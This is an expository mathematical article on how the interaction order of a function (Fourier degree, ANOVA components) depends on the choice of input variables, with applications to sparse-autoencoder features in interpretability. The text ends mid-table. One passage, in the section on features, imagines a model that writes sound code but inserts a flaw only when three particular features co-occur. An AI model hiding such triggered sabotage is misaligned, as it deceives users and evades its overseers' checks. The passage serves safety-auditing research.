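# How interaction order depends on the choice of input variables

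## What interaction order is and why it matters for understanding networks

The interaction order of a function is the largest number of input variables that appear together in one term of the function's expansion. A function of order one is a sum of separate contributions, one per variable. In a function of order two, at least one pair of variables has a joint effect beyond their separate contributions. The order can be as high as the number of variables. The idea is old in statistics and complexity theory. It matters for understanding neural networks because the order of a network's computation affects how long a complete description of that computation must be.

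Interaction order depends on both the function and the choice of input variables. Rewriting the same function in other variables that carry exactly the same information can change the order from the highest possible value to the lowest.

### Bits, parities and the Fourier expansion

The simplest setting is a function of $n$ bits. Write a bit as $+1$ when it is off and $-1$ when it is on. This looks backwards, but it makes the parity (XOR) of several bits, which is on when an odd number of them are on, equal to their product. There are $2^n$ subsets of the bits and so $2^n$ parities, if one counts the empty subset, whose parity is the constant 1. Every real-valued function of the bits is a weighted sum of these parities, in exactly one way:

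$$f(x) = \sum_{S} \hat f(S)\,\chi_S(x), \qquad \chi_S(x) = \prod_{i \in S} x_i .$$

This sum is the Fourier expansion of $f$. O'Donnell's *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, the field's textbook, presents it as $f$ written as a real multilinear polynomial, in which no variable is raised to a power above one. Higher powers are unnecessary because $x_i^2 = 1$. The weight $\hat f(S)$, called the Fourier coefficient of $S$, is the average of $f(x)\chi_S(x)$ over all $2^n$ inputs. This works because the product of two different parities is the parity of some non-empty subset, which averages to zero. Averaging $f\chi_S$ therefore removes every term except the one for $S$.

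Take the AND of two bits, which is on ($-1$) only when both bits are on. Four inputs are enough to compute everything:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $f$ | $f x_1$ | $f x_2$ | $f x_1 x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| average | | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 |

The averages in the bottom row are the four coefficients, so

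$$f = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 - \tfrac12 x_1 x_2 .$$

The Fourier support of a function is the collection of subsets whose coefficients are not zero. For AND, it contains all four subsets. The Fourier degree is the size of the largest subset in the support, and for functions of bits, interaction order means Fourier degree. AND has order 2, as does the XOR of the two bits, whose expansion is the single term $x_1x_2$.

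AND and XOR both have order 2, but they behave quite differently. For uniformly random inputs, the squared coefficients of the non-empty subsets add up to the variance of $f$, and the order-$k$ share is the fraction of that variance that comes from subsets of exactly $k$ bits. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012), a set of workshop notes with the same title as the textbook, defines this quantity before division by the variance as the weight at level $k$. AND has variance 3/4. Its two single-bit terms contribute 1/4 each, so its order-1 share is two thirds and its order-2 share is one third. XOR has an order-2 share of 1, so its best additive approximation is a constant. Shares matter in practice because a function that is measured rather than defined will nearly always have some tiny coefficient on a large subset, which makes its strict order nearly useless as a description.

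The same kind of decomposition exists for variables that are not bits. The analysis of variance, or ANOVA, splits a function of independent random variables into a constant, a term for each variable, a term for each pair and so on, and the variances of these terms add up to the variance of the whole. Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria*, worked out how this relates to the Fourier expansion for bits. If the polynomial of a function of bits stays the same but each variable is uniformly distributed over the interval between its two values, the variance of the term for $S$ is the squared Fourier coefficient divided by $3^{|S|}$. For AND, the share of the single-variable terms rises from 2/3 to 6/7, and the share of the pair term falls from 1/3 to 1/7. The order is 2 in both cases, but the shares depend on how the inputs are distributed, even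 when the choice of variables stays the same.

### Order in *Perceptrons*

The idea of classifying computations by order goes back to Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of the simplest pattern-recognising machines of the day. A perceptron decides whether a figure $X$, a set of black points on a grid $R$, has some property $\psi$, such as being convex. It evaluates a family of partial predicates $\varphi$, each a yes-or-no test of the figure, multiplies each result by a weight, and answers yes when the total exceeds a threshold:

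$$\psi(X) = 1 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \sum_{\varphi} \alpha_\varphi\, \varphi(X) > \theta .$$

A perceptron has order at most $k$ if none of its partial predicates depends on more than $k$ points of the grid. The order of a property is the smallest $k$ for which some perceptron of order at most $k$ computes it. Minsky and Papert stated this definition formally in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967).

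Minsky and Papert limited the partial predicates because, as they wrote, "If we do not make restrictions, we do not get a theory." Without a limit, $\psi$ itself could be one of the partial predicates, and the final stage could just output its value. Every computation would then count as a trivial combination of simple parts, so the classification would not distinguish between computations. They considered limiting either the distance between the points that a partial predicate depends on or the number of those points, and found the second more fruitful.

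Convexity has order at most 3, because a figure fails to be convex exactly when it contains two points $p$ and $r$ but not some point $q$ on the line between them, and a perceptron can test each such triple independently. Connectedness has no finite order that holds for grids of every size. On a 100 by 100 grid with its opposite edges joined, a perceptron that detects connectedness needs partial predicates that each depend on many hundreds of points.

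Parity, the property of containing an odd number of points, is the extreme case. Minsky and Papert proved that its order is $|R|$, the number of points in the whole grid. Rearranging the points does not change a figure's parity, so we can average the weights over all rearrangements and assume that, for each $j$, all tests of the form "these $j$ points are all black" have the same weight. A figure with $t$ points passes $\binom{t}{j}$ such tests, which is a polynomial of degree $j$ in $t$. The weighted sum of all the tests is therefore a polynomial in $t$ whose degree is at most the order. Parity flips each time $t$ increases by one, so this polynomial minus the threshold must change sign $|R|$ times between $t = 0$ and $t = |R|$, which requires a degree of at least $|R|$.

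Minsky and Papert's order differs from the Fourier degree because it allows a final threshold on the weighted sum. Written with 0 and 1, the AND of three bits is the test $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 > 2$, so it has order 1 in their sense, but its Fourier degree is 3. If the weighted sum must instead equal the function exactly, the two notions coincide. Filmus's lecture slides on Boolean functions state this equivalence: a function has degree at most $d$ exactly when it is a linear combination of functions that each depend on $d$ coordinates. Complexity theorists now call the version with the threshold the threshold degree. Parity has the highest possible value under either definition. From here on, the order of a function of bits means its Fourier degree.

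Low order is rare under both definitions. Anthony (2026), in *Almost every Boolean function has central threshold degree*, proved a 1991 conjecture that nearly all functions of $n$ bits have threshold degree $n/2$, or one of the two nearest integers when $n$ is odd. The Fourier degree of a random function is usually $n$, because its coefficient on the full set of bits is an average of $2^n$ random signs and is zero only if they cancel exactly. For 20 bits, that happens in fewer than one in a thousand functions. So if a trained network did have order two or three in thousands of variables, its order would be far lower than that of almost every function it might have computed.

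### Features, and the hope of listing them

Measuring interaction order in a network requires a choice of variables. The state of each layer is a list of $d$ numbers, called activations, and a single activation rarely corresponds to anything a person can name. A dictionary feature is a direction in the $d$-dimensional space of activations, and a dictionary usually contains far more than $d$ of them. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the popularity of this idea to a 2022 claim by Elhage and colleagues that networks represent features of their input as directions. For example, when researchers strengthened a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, the model began to write about the bridge. The survey also lists representations that no single direction captures, such as days of the week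 arranged in a circle, so a dictionary of directions may well miss part of what a network uses.

Researchers often find such dictionaries with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of a large one. Given an activation vector $a$, the SAE computes $m$ coefficients $c_1, \dots, c_m$, most of them zero, and rebuilds the vector as $c_1 v_1 + \dots + c_m v_m$, where the $v_i$ are learned directions and $m$ is usually much larger than $d$. Training balances the accuracy of the rebuilt vector against the number or size of the nonzero coefficients. Researchers don't specify the features in advance; after training, they look at which texts activate each one and try to name it. Lee and colleagues cite an early success, a feature for words beginning with "w" in the small language model Pythia-70M.

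If a dictionary of features captured everything a network computes with, one could hope to check the network by establishing what each feature does and confirming that none is dangerous. Interpretability researchers call this hope enumerative safety. Checking single features would not be enough, however. A model might write sound code in general and insert a flaw only when three particular features are active together, and inspecting the three separately could miss it. The check also has to cover combinations, up to the largest size at which features have joint effects. That size is the interaction order of the network's output in the features.

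For a dictionary of a million features the counts grow like this, with the time a machine would need at a million checks per second:

| Features taken together | Number of combinations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^6$ | 1 second |
| 2 | $5 \times 10^{11}$ | 6 days |
| 3 | $1.7 \times 10^{17}$ | 5,300 years |
| 4 | $4.2 \times 10^{22}$ | 1.3 billion years |

So the order would determine whether a complete list is conceivable. The table is a worst case, since most combinations may never occur. If only a hundred features are active on a given input, that input involves 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, which is manageable, but covering all possible inputs is again difficult. A high-order function can also be easy to describe once somebody has found the description. The parity of a million features, for example, is a single term. A low order would bound the search when nobody knows beforehand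 which combinations matter.

### The same function with order three and order one

Take three bits and let the function be their parity, $f = x_1x_2x_3$. Its order is 3, the highest that three bits allow, and its order-3 share is 1. Now describe the same inputs by three other bits:

$$y_1 = x_1x_2x_3, \qquad y_2 = x_2, \qquad y_3 = x_3 .$$

The new bits keep all the information in the old ones, because $x_1$, the only old bit missing from the new list, can be recovered as $y_1y_2y_3 = x_1x_2^2x_3^2 = x_1$. The eight possible inputs therefore correspond one to one with the eight settings of the new bits, and if the old bits are independent fair coins, so are the new ones. In the new variables, $f$ is just $y_1$, so its order is 1. The old bit $x_1$, which had order 1 as an input variable, now has order 3.

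Here is what happens to all seven non-constant parities:

| In the old bits | Order | In the new bits | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | $y_1y_2y_3$ | 3 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | $y_2$ | 1 |
| $x_3$ | 1 | $y_3$ | 1 |
| $x_1x_2$ | 2 | $y_1y_3$ | 2 |
| $x_1x_3$ | 2 | $y_1y_2$ | 2 |
| $x_2x_3$ | 2 | $y_2y_3$ | 2 |
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | 3 | $y_1$ | 1 |

Each column of orders contains three 1s, three 2s and one 3, so the change of variables changes which functions are simple but not how many. The same is true of any invertible replacement of bits by parities.

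The variable $y_1$ is also the trivial solution that Minsky and Papert wanted to exclude, in which one of the parts is the answer itself. They could exclude it because the problem came with a grid, so everyone agreed what a point was and could count how many points a test depended on. A dictionary of features has no such grid. A training procedure produces the features, and another procedure, or another run of the same one, might produce $y_1$ where the first produced $x_1$.

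Lee and colleagues describe a similar case in a real network, from experiments by Nanda and colleagues on a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes, which are weighted sums of activations, were fitted to tell white stones from black ones and were right 62 to 75 per cent of the time. Probes fitted to tell the stones of the player about to move from the opponent's reached 99 per cent accuracy at the fourth of seven layers. For an occupied square, "mine or yours" is the XOR of the stone's colour and the colour of the player to move. Given whose turn it is, either description determines the other, and each is a two-variable interaction when written in terms of the other and the player to move. An analyst who considered only black and white would have concluded that the network's representation was more complicated than it is. The probes measure what a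 weighted sum can read out of the activations, not the order of the network's output, but they suggest that a network's internal workings can favour one of two logically equivalent descriptions.

A claim of low order could be about the network's function, the variables that somebody chose, or the method that produced those variables, and these would support very different conclusions about safety. Lee and colleagues argue similarly that claims about linear representations are well defined only once one has fixed the model, the place in the model, the definition of the feature and the data. There is also a mathematical question of whether any notion of order stays the same under a change of variables. The Fourier degree does not, but Anthony observes that changes of variables like the one above preserve the degree of a polynomial whose arithmetic is modulo 2, even though they need not preserve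 the degree of a real polynomial.

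## Recoding each variable separately

The change of variables in the three-bit example altered the orders because the new bit $y_1$ combined three old ones. Recoding each variable separately leaves every order unchanged. For bits, the only relabellings of the inputs that leave every order unchanged are those that recode each bit separately, reorder the bits, or do both.

### Writing bits as 0 and 1

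Most programmers would write a bit as 0 when it is off and 1 when it is on, rather than as $+1$ and $-1$. Let $b_i$ be bit $i$ in the programmers' coding, so that $x_i = 1 - 2b_i$ and $b_i = (1 - x_i)/2$. If AND outputs 1 when both bits are on and 0 otherwise, it is the single term $b_1b_2$. Substituting gives

$$b_1b_2 = \frac{1-x_1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-x_2}{2} = \tfrac14 - \tfrac14 x_1 - \tfrac14 x_2 + \tfrac14 x_1x_2 .$$

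One term has become four, but the highest-order term still contains two variables. (The earlier expansion of AND has coefficients of $\pm\tfrac12$ because it also recodes the output, as $1 - 2b_1b_2$.) XOR instead has one term in the $x$ coding, $x_1x_2$, and three in the $b$ coding, $b_1 + b_2 - 2b_1b_2$.

Grabisch and Labreuche derive the general conversion. If $a_K$ is the coefficient of the product of the $b_i$ in $K$, then

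$$\hat f(S) = (-1)^{|S|} \sum_{K \supseteq S} \frac{a_K}{2^{|K|}} .$$

The Fourier coefficient of $S$ therefore depends only on the 0/1 coefficients of $S$ and of larger sets that contain it. When $S$ has the highest order present, no larger set contributes, so $\hat f(S) = (-\tfrac12)^{|S|} a_S$. Recoding changes the size and perhaps the sign of a highest-order coefficient, but cannot make it zero. Lower-order coefficients can change from zero to nonzero or from nonzero to zero.

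The number of terms is much less stable than the order. The parity of 20 bits has one term in $\pm1$ coding and over a million in 0/1 coding, and the reverse is true of the AND of 20 bits. So a function can have few interactions in one coding and many in another, but their maximum order stays the same, because any two numerical codings of a bit differ only by a scale factor and an added constant.

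### Variables with more than two values

Polynomial degree is the wrong measure of interaction order for a variable with many values, because $z^2$ has degree 2 but involves only one variable. The ANOVA decomposition, also called the Hoeffding or Efron–Stein decomposition, defines order without polynomials. Its component $f_S$, for a subset $S$ of the independent variables $X_1, \dots, X_n$, depends only on the variables in $S$ and averages to zero over any one of them, with the others fixed at any values. The order of $f$ is the size of the largest $S$ whose component is not zero.

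*The power of time reversal in Hamiltonian property testing* (2026), a paper on quantum systems that needs the decomposition as a tool, proves that it exists using two operations per variable. Let $E_i$ average a function over $X_i$, and let $L_i = 1 - E_i$ keep whatever the averaging removes. Since $E_i + L_i$ changes nothing, one can apply it for every variable and multiply out. With two variables this gives

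$$f = E_1E_2f + L_1E_2f + E_1L_2f + L_1L_2f ,$$

which is a constant, an effect of $X_1$, an effect of $X_2$ and an interaction. Because the variables are independent, the averages can be taken in any order and different components are uncorrelated, which is why their variances add up. For uniformly random bits the components are exactly the terms of the Fourier expansion. *Sparse reconstruction in spin systems I* (2020) states that the decomposition is unique for every function of independent variables whose square has a finite average.

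The components do not depend on the numbers that label a variable's values. Averaging over a temperature, for example, requires only the possible temperatures and their probabilities, so the thermometer can be marked in Celsius, in Fahrenheit or with an arbitrary code for each reading. *Berry-Esseen bounds for functionals of independent random variables* (2020) defines the components using the information that the variables in $S$ carry, not their numerical values. An invertible recoding of each variable keeps that information, so every component takes the same value in the same situation, and the order and the order-$k$ shares do not change.

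Recoding each variable separately can make a formula look simpler without changing its interaction order. For example, if we recode two positive numbers $z_1$ and $z_2$ as their logarithms, $u_i = \log z_i$, their product $z_1z_2$ becomes $e^{u_1+u_2}$. This function depends on the inputs only through their sum, but its order is still 2 because it can't be written as a function of $u_1$ plus a function of $u_2$.

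Changing the probabilities changes the shares, as it did for the AND of two bits, but not the highest order, as long as the variables are independent and every value has nonzero probability. As with bits, a function has order at most $k$ exactly when it is a sum of functions of at most $k$ variables each, and this condition does not depend on the probabilities.

Independence matters because it guarantees that every combination of values can occur. If exactly $m$ of $n$ bits are on in every input, the parity of all $n$ bits is a constant, so it has order 0. *A Survey of Cameron-Liebler Sets and Low Degree Boolean Functions* (Ihringer, 2024) shows with a short formula that no function on such inputs has order above $m$. For each set $S$ of $m$ bits, the formula multiplies the product of the $b_i$ in $S$ by the function's value when exactly those bits are on, then adds up the results. On any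 permitted input exactly one of these products equals 1 and the rest equal 0, so the sum is correct. If a dictionary had exactly 50 features on for every text, with each feature either on or off, any function of those features would have order at most 50, and we would learn nothing about the network from that limit.

### Why only permutations and flips preserve the order of bits

When $n$ bits $x_1, \dots, x_n$ can take all $2^n$ settings, a relabelling assigns to each setting a different setting of $n$ new bits $y_1, \dots, y_n$. If each new bit has order 1 as a function of the old bits, then the new bits must be the old bits in some order, with some of them possibly flipped.

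The proof uses the fact that a function of order 1 whose only values are $+1$ and $-1$ is a single bit or its negation. Such a function has the form $g = c + c_1x_1 + \dots + c_nx_n$.

- Flipping bit $i$ changes $g$ by $2c_i$, up to sign. Two values of $g$ can differ only by 0 or 2, so each $c_i$ is 0, 1 or $-1$.
- If two of these coefficients were nonzero, one could flip both bits so that their effects add up, and $g$ would change by 4, which is impossible. So $g = c \pm x_i$ for a single $i$.
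- The two values of $c \pm x_i$ are $c+1$ and $c-1$. They can be $+1$ and $-1$ only if $c = 0$.

Each new bit $y_j$ is therefore $x_i$ or $-x_i$ for some $i$. Two new bits cannot come from the same old bit, because one would then determine the other, so the relabelling would merge different inputs. Every old bit therefore appears exactly once, and the relabelling is a permutation with flips. Conversely, a permutation with flips preserves the order of every function, because it only renames the variables in each term and changes some signs.

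There are $n!$ permutations and $2^n$ choices of flips. For $n = 3$, they combine to give 48 relabellings out of the $8! = 40{,}320$ ways to rearrange eight settings, or one in 840. These 48 are the rotations and reflections of a cube whose corners are the eight settings. For $n = 4$, there are 384 relabellings out of about 21 trillion rearrangements. O'Donnell (2021) credits Ninomiya in 1958 and Golomb in 1959 with using Fourier coefficients to classify functions that differ only by symmetries of the bits. The exercises in his textbook extend this classification to flips.

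If a relabelling's new bits are almost purely of order 1, each is almost a copy of an old bit or its negation. This follows from the Friedgut–Kalai–Naor theorem, which *Dictators are most informative* (2026) states for $\pm1$-valued functions whose squared Fourier coefficients above order 1 add up to at most $\eta$. Such a function agrees with a constant, a single bit or a negated bit on all but a fraction $C\eta$ of inputs, where $C$ does not depend on the number of bits. A new bit in a relabelling is on for exactly half of the inputs, which rules out the constant when $\eta$ is small. The theorem requires $\eta$ to be small. For example, the majority of three bits has an order-1 share of 3/4, and it agrees with each of its bits on only six of the eight inputs.

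Two-valued functions of order 2 or 3 can also depend on only a few bits. Ihringer reports a maximum of four bits for order 2 and ten for order 3. One of the four-bit functions tests whether its bits are in sorted order, rising or falling. A yes-or-no output with order exactly 3 in thousands of binary features would therefore depend on at most ten of them. A real-valued output can depend on every feature even at order 1, as a weighted sum does.

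The order therefore depends on how the input is split into variables. For example, if a playing card's suit is one variable with four values, every function of it has order 1, whatever the suits are called. But the suit can also be split into two bits. Bridge players distinguish red suits from black, major suits (hearts and spades) from minor, and pointed suits (diamonds and spades) from rounded. Any two of these bits identify the suit, and the choice of pair is arbitrary. Each bit is the XOR of the other two, up to a flip, so "pointed" has order 2 if the variables are red/black and major/minor, but order 1 if they are red/black and pointed/rounded.

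### The highest order and the order-$k$ shares

The highest order can give a poor idea of how a function behaves. The AND of three bits, with values 0 and 1, is the single third-order term $b_1b_2b_3$. One might expect a purely third-order function, but in $\pm1$ coding it is

$$b_1b_2b_3 = \tfrac18(1-x_1)(1-x_2)(1-x_3),$$

and multiplying out gives seven non-constant terms with coefficients of $\pm\tfrac18$. For uniformly random bits each contributes the same variance, 1/64. Three of the terms contain one bit, three contain a pair and one contains all three, so the order-1 share is 3/7, the order-2 share is 3/7 and the order-3 share is only 1/7.

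These shares move when the bits are not fair coins. If each bit is on with probability $p$, independently of the others, write $b_i = p + (b_i - p)$. The part in brackets averages to zero and has variance $p(1-p)$. Multiplying out the three factors again gives the ANOVA components, and with $r = (1-p)/p$ the order-$k$ share comes to

$$\frac{\binom{3}{k}\, r^k}{(1+r)^3 - 1} .$$

The same method works for the parity of three bits, and comparing the two is instructive:

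| Chance that each bit is on | AND, order 1 | AND, order 2 | AND, order 3 | Parity, order 1 | Parity, order 2 | Parity, order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 89.7% | 10.0% | 0.4% | 60.0% | 33.7% | 6.3% |
| 0.5 | 42.9% | 42.9% | 14.3% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 2.7% | 24.3% | 73.0% | 60.0% | 33.7% | 6.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.03% | 2.9% | 97.0% | 96.0% | 4.0% | 0.05% |

Both functions have order 3 in every row, but when bits are rarely on, the AND is almost entirely third-order and the parity is almost additive. The parity is almost additive because two bits are hardly ever on together, so it nearly always equals the number of bits that are on. The AND is zero on almost every input, and learning that one of its bits is on barely changes the chance that all three are on.

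The bottom row also shows why the 0/1 polynomial of AND has only one term. As $p$ shrinks, $b_i - p$ approaches $b_i$, and the ANOVA components approach the terms of that polynomial. A 0/1 coefficient measures a joint effect with every other bit off, while a Fourier coefficient averages the effect over all settings of the other bits.

A sparse autoencoder leaves most of its features inactive on any given text, so the rows with rare bits are more relevant to a network in ordinary use. If a researcher instead keeps or removes each active feature with equal probability, the row for 0.5 applies, and the third-order share for the same AND is much smaller. The residuals that researchers have measured in language models also depend on this choice.

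### Recoding the output

Recoding the output can also remove interactions, even when the inputs stay the same. Suppose a function is 0.01 when two bits are off, 0.1 when either one is on and 1 when both are on. The second bit adds 0.09 if the first is off and 0.9 if it is on, so the two interact strongly. The base-10 logarithms of these values are $-2$, $-1$ and $0$, which makes the function additive. Loftus (1978) warned psychologists about this problem in *On interpretation of interactions*. He drew four hypothetical curves relating the probability of a correct answer to the quality of the memory behind it; two preserved an interaction found in the probabilities, one removed it and one reversed it. If no effect is exactly zero, the only interactions that survive every increasing transformation are crossovers, in which one variable changes the direction of the other's effect, as in XOR.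 *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) classified the 66 significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* and counted only four as nonremovable. It treated cases in which one variable has no effect at one setting of the other, as in AND, as borderline. An exact AND keeps its order under any recoding that leaves its two values distinct, but data can rarely show that an effect is exactly zero rather than small. Even a small effect can make an interaction removable, as in the example above, where the effects of 0.09 and 0.9 become equal after taking logarithms. Work on testing for removable interactions continues in *The monotonic linear model* (2026). The same issue arises with language models, because one can record a model's output as a probability or as a log-probability, and the two may have different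 orders in the same features.

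## Replacing bits by their XORs

An XOR change of variables replaces $n$ bits by $n$ parities that together determine the original bits, as in the example that reduced the parity of three bits from order 3 to order 1. If the old bits are independent fair coins, so are the new ones. Reordering the bits is the only XOR change that preserves every interaction order, by the result of the previous section.

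To count the XOR changes, choose the new bits one at a time. The first can be any of the $2^n - 1$ non-constant parities. Once $k$ new bits are in place, their XORs account for $2^k$ parities, including the constant, and the next new bit must lie outside these. This gives

$$(2^n - 1)(2^n - 2)(2^n - 4)\cdots(2^n - 2^{n-1})$$

possibilities. Beretta, Battistin and colleagues (2018), in *The Stochastic Complexity of Spin Models*, needed this number to classify statistical models. For three bits it is $7 \times 6 \times 4 = 168$, or 28 if the order in which one lists the new bits doesn't matter. The 2017 preprint of *The Stochastic complexity of spin models* gives 20,160 for four bits and about $0.289 \times 2^{n^2}$ for large $n$. So if someone picks $n$ different parities at random, they form a valid set of new bits about 29 per cent of the time.

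### How the coefficients move

Let $b$ be the column of old bits and $c$ the column of new bits. Each old bit is the XOR of some new bits, so $b = Ac$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix of zeros and ones and all sums are modulo 2. A function $f$ of the old bits becomes $g(c) = f(Ac)$ in the new ones.

Let $s$ be a column with a 1 for each bit in some subset and a 0 for every other bit. The parity of that subset is $\chi_s(b) = (-1)^{s \cdot b}$. Substituting $b = Ac$ gives

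$$\chi_s(Ac) = (-1)^{s \cdot Ac} = (-1)^{(A^{T}s)\cdot c} = \chi_{A^{T}s}(c),$$

where $A^T$ is the transpose of $A$. A parity of old bits is therefore a single parity of new bits. Making this replacement in every term of the Fourier expansion of $f$ gives

$$g(c) = \sum_s \hat f(s)\,\chi_{A^T s}(c), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat g(A^{T}s) = \hat f(s).$$

Tsang, Xie and Zhang (2015) state the same rule in *Fourier Sparsity of GF(2) Polynomials*. Since $A^T$ is invertible, it sends different subsets to different subsets, so coefficients never merge or split. Each coefficient keeps its value but may move to a subset of a different size, which is why the order and the order-$k$ shares can change. An arbitrary relabelling of the $2^n$ settings, however, can turn one parity into a sum of many.

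In a small example, we can replace each old bit with the product of new bits that equals it and cancel the squares, without writing down the matrix, as in the three-bit example.

XORing one bit onto any number of others changes the order by at most 1. Suppose bit $k$ stays as it is and $y_j = x_jx_k$ for each bit $j$ that we XOR it onto. Then $x_j = y_jy_k$, so rewriting a term in the new variables may add or remove bit $k$ but keeps all its other bits. *Searching for Regularity in Bounded Functions* (2022) uses this fact in a proof about fixing the XORs of pairs of bits. XORing several bits onto one can change the order by more, as in the three-bit example, where it moved $x_1$ from order 1 to order 3.

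The order-$k$ shares need more care when the bits are not fair coins. Suppose two independent bits are each on with probability 0.1, and we replace the first with their XOR, which is on with probability 0.18. The XOR and the second bit are both on with probability 0.09, but if they were independent, this probability would be 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.018. The ANOVA decomposition assumes independent variables, so it does not apply to the new ones. The highest order is still well defined, because every setting of the new bits can occur. The shares below assume fair coins.

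### What stays the same

An XOR change preserves the value of each nonzero coefficient and therefore the number of them, which Tsang and colleagues call the Fourier sparsity. It also preserves loops, which is what Beretta and colleagues call sets of parities whose product is 1. For example, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ form a loop because each bit appears twice in their product.

The rank of the support therefore does not change either. The rank is the largest number of parities we can choose from the support so that none is a product of others. Chakraborty, Mande and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Chang's-lemma-type bounds for Boolean functions*, call it the Fourier rank. If the rank is $r$, we can choose $r$ parities from the support as new bits so that all the others are products of these. The function then depends on only these $r$ bits, so its order is at most $r$.

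Loops also determine which functions an XOR change can make additive. Consider the real-valued functions

$$x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + x_3x_4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + x_1x_3 .$$

Both functions have order 2. The terms of the first contain no loop, so each can become a new bit, and the function becomes $y_1 + y_2 + y_3$. The terms of the second multiply to 1, so each is the product of the other two. At least one of them must therefore have order 2 or more in every set of new bits. In general, an XOR change can reduce a real-valued function to order 1 exactly when its non-constant terms contain no loop.

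Functions with only two values are much more constrained. As the previous section showed, a function with values $\pm1$ and order 1 is a single bit or its negation. An XOR change can therefore bring a non-constant $\pm1$-valued function to order 1 only if the function is a parity or the negation of one. For three bits, that is 14 functions out of 256. Chakraborty and colleagues cite a bound by Sanyal that a $\pm1$-valued function with $k$ nonzero coefficients has rank at most a constant times $\sqrt{k}\log k$, which implies that loops are common in such functions. They sharpened the bound for functions that are rarely on.

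The F2-degree also stays the same when we replace bits by their XORs, provided we can recover the old bits from the new ones. Any yes-or-no function of bits can be written as a polynomial in which addition means XOR and multiplication means AND. This polynomial is unique if no variable appears twice in a product, and its degree is the F2-degree. For example, the parity of three bits is $b_1 + b_2 + b_3$, which has F2-degree 1. If we substitute XORs of new bits for the old ones and multiply out, a product of $k$ old bits becomes a sum of products of at most $k$ new bits, so the degree can't rise. Substituting back can't raise it either, so it is the same in both sets of variables.

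*Analysis of Boolean Functions* states that the F2-degree is also never larger than the order. A function with values 0 and 1 can be written as an ordinary polynomial by adding one product for each input on which the function is 1. Each product has a factor $b_i$ for every bit that is on in that input and $1 - b_i$ for every bit that is off. Multiplying out gives integer coefficients, and reducing them modulo 2 gives the F2 polynomial. This reduction removes the terms with even coefficients and adds no new ones, so the F2-degree is at most the ordinary degree, which equals the order.

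Together, these two facts give a lower bound that holds for every XOR change at once. For any yes-or-no function,

$$\text{F2-degree} \;\le\; \text{lowest order under any XOR change} \;\le\; \text{Fourier rank}.$$

### The majority of three bits

The majority of three bits takes the value that at least two of them share. In $\pm1$ coding it is

$$\text{Maj} = \tfrac12\,(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - x_1x_2x_3).$$

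This has order 3, with an order-1 share of 3/4 and an order-3 share of 1/4. Now keep the first two bits and replace the third by a bit that records whether bits 1 and 3 agree:

$$y_1 = x_1, \qquad y_2 = x_2, \qquad y_3 = x_1x_3 .$$

Then $x_3 = y_1y_3$ and $x_1x_2x_3 = y_2y_3$, so

$$\text{Maj} = \tfrac12\,(y_1 + y_2 + y_1y_3 - y_2y_3) = \frac{1+y_3}{2}\,y_1 + \frac{1-y_3}{2}\,y_2 .$$

If bits 1 and 3 agree, then $y_3 = 1$ and the function returns bit 1. If they disagree, they cancel and the function returns bit 2. The order is now 2, and orders 1 and 2 each have a share of one half.

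No XOR change can reduce it further. As an ordinary polynomial in zeros and ones, the majority is

$$b_1b_2 + b_1b_3 + b_2b_3 - 2b_1b_2b_3 ,$$

and the last term disappears modulo 2. The F2-degree is therefore 2, which makes 2 the lowest possible order. Counting coefficients leads to the same result: the majority has four nonzero coefficients, and only three single bits are available to hold them.

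How easy would it be to find a good set of new bits by luck? For three bits one can check all 28 sets. Each of the seven non-constant parities equals the product $y_1y_2y_3$ in exactly four of them, and a function has order 3 exactly when its coefficient on that product is nonzero. This gives the following counts:

| Function of three bits | Sets in which it has order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
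| Parity | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Majority | 0 | 12 | 16 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 28 |

The original bits are among the four worst sets for parity and the 16 worst for majority. For AND, the choice makes no difference.

### AND and the inner product

AND has order $n$ under every XOR change because all its coefficients are nonzero. An XOR change can move the coefficient of any non-empty subset to the full set of $n$ bits, so if one of these coefficients is zero, some XOR change gives the function order $n-1$ or less. A function therefore has order $n$ under every XOR change exactly when all its coefficients on non-empty subsets are nonzero.

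With values $\pm1$, the AND of $n$ bits is

$$1 - 2\prod_{i=1}^n \frac{1-x_i}{2},$$

and every non-constant term has coefficient $2^{1-n}$ or $-2^{1-n}$. Its order is $n$ whatever parities we choose. Even the order-$k$ shares stay the same, because the squared coefficients are all equal and moving them around has no effect. The order-$k$ share is always $\binom{n}{k}/(2^n-1)$.

The F2-degree of AND is also $n$, so either argument would have been enough. They come apart for the inner product modulo 2. For an even number of bits, this is

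$$b_1b_2 + b_3b_4 + \dots + b_{n-1}b_n \pmod 2 ,$$

which has F2-degree 2. In $\pm1$ coding, XOR becomes multiplication, so the function is a product of two-bit ANDs:

$$\prod_{\text{pairs}} \tfrac12\,(1 + x_i + x_j - x_ix_j).$$

Multiplying this out means choosing one of four terms from each of the $n/2$ factors. Every subset of the $n$ bits arises from exactly one combination of choices, with coefficient $2^{-n/2}$ or $-2^{-n/2}$. All $2^n$ coefficients are nonzero, so the inner product has order $n$ under every XOR change. A low F2-degree therefore does not guarantee a low order.

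| Function | Nonzero coefficients | F2-degree | Lowest order under an XOR change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of $n$ bits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority of 3 bits | 4 | 2 | 2 |
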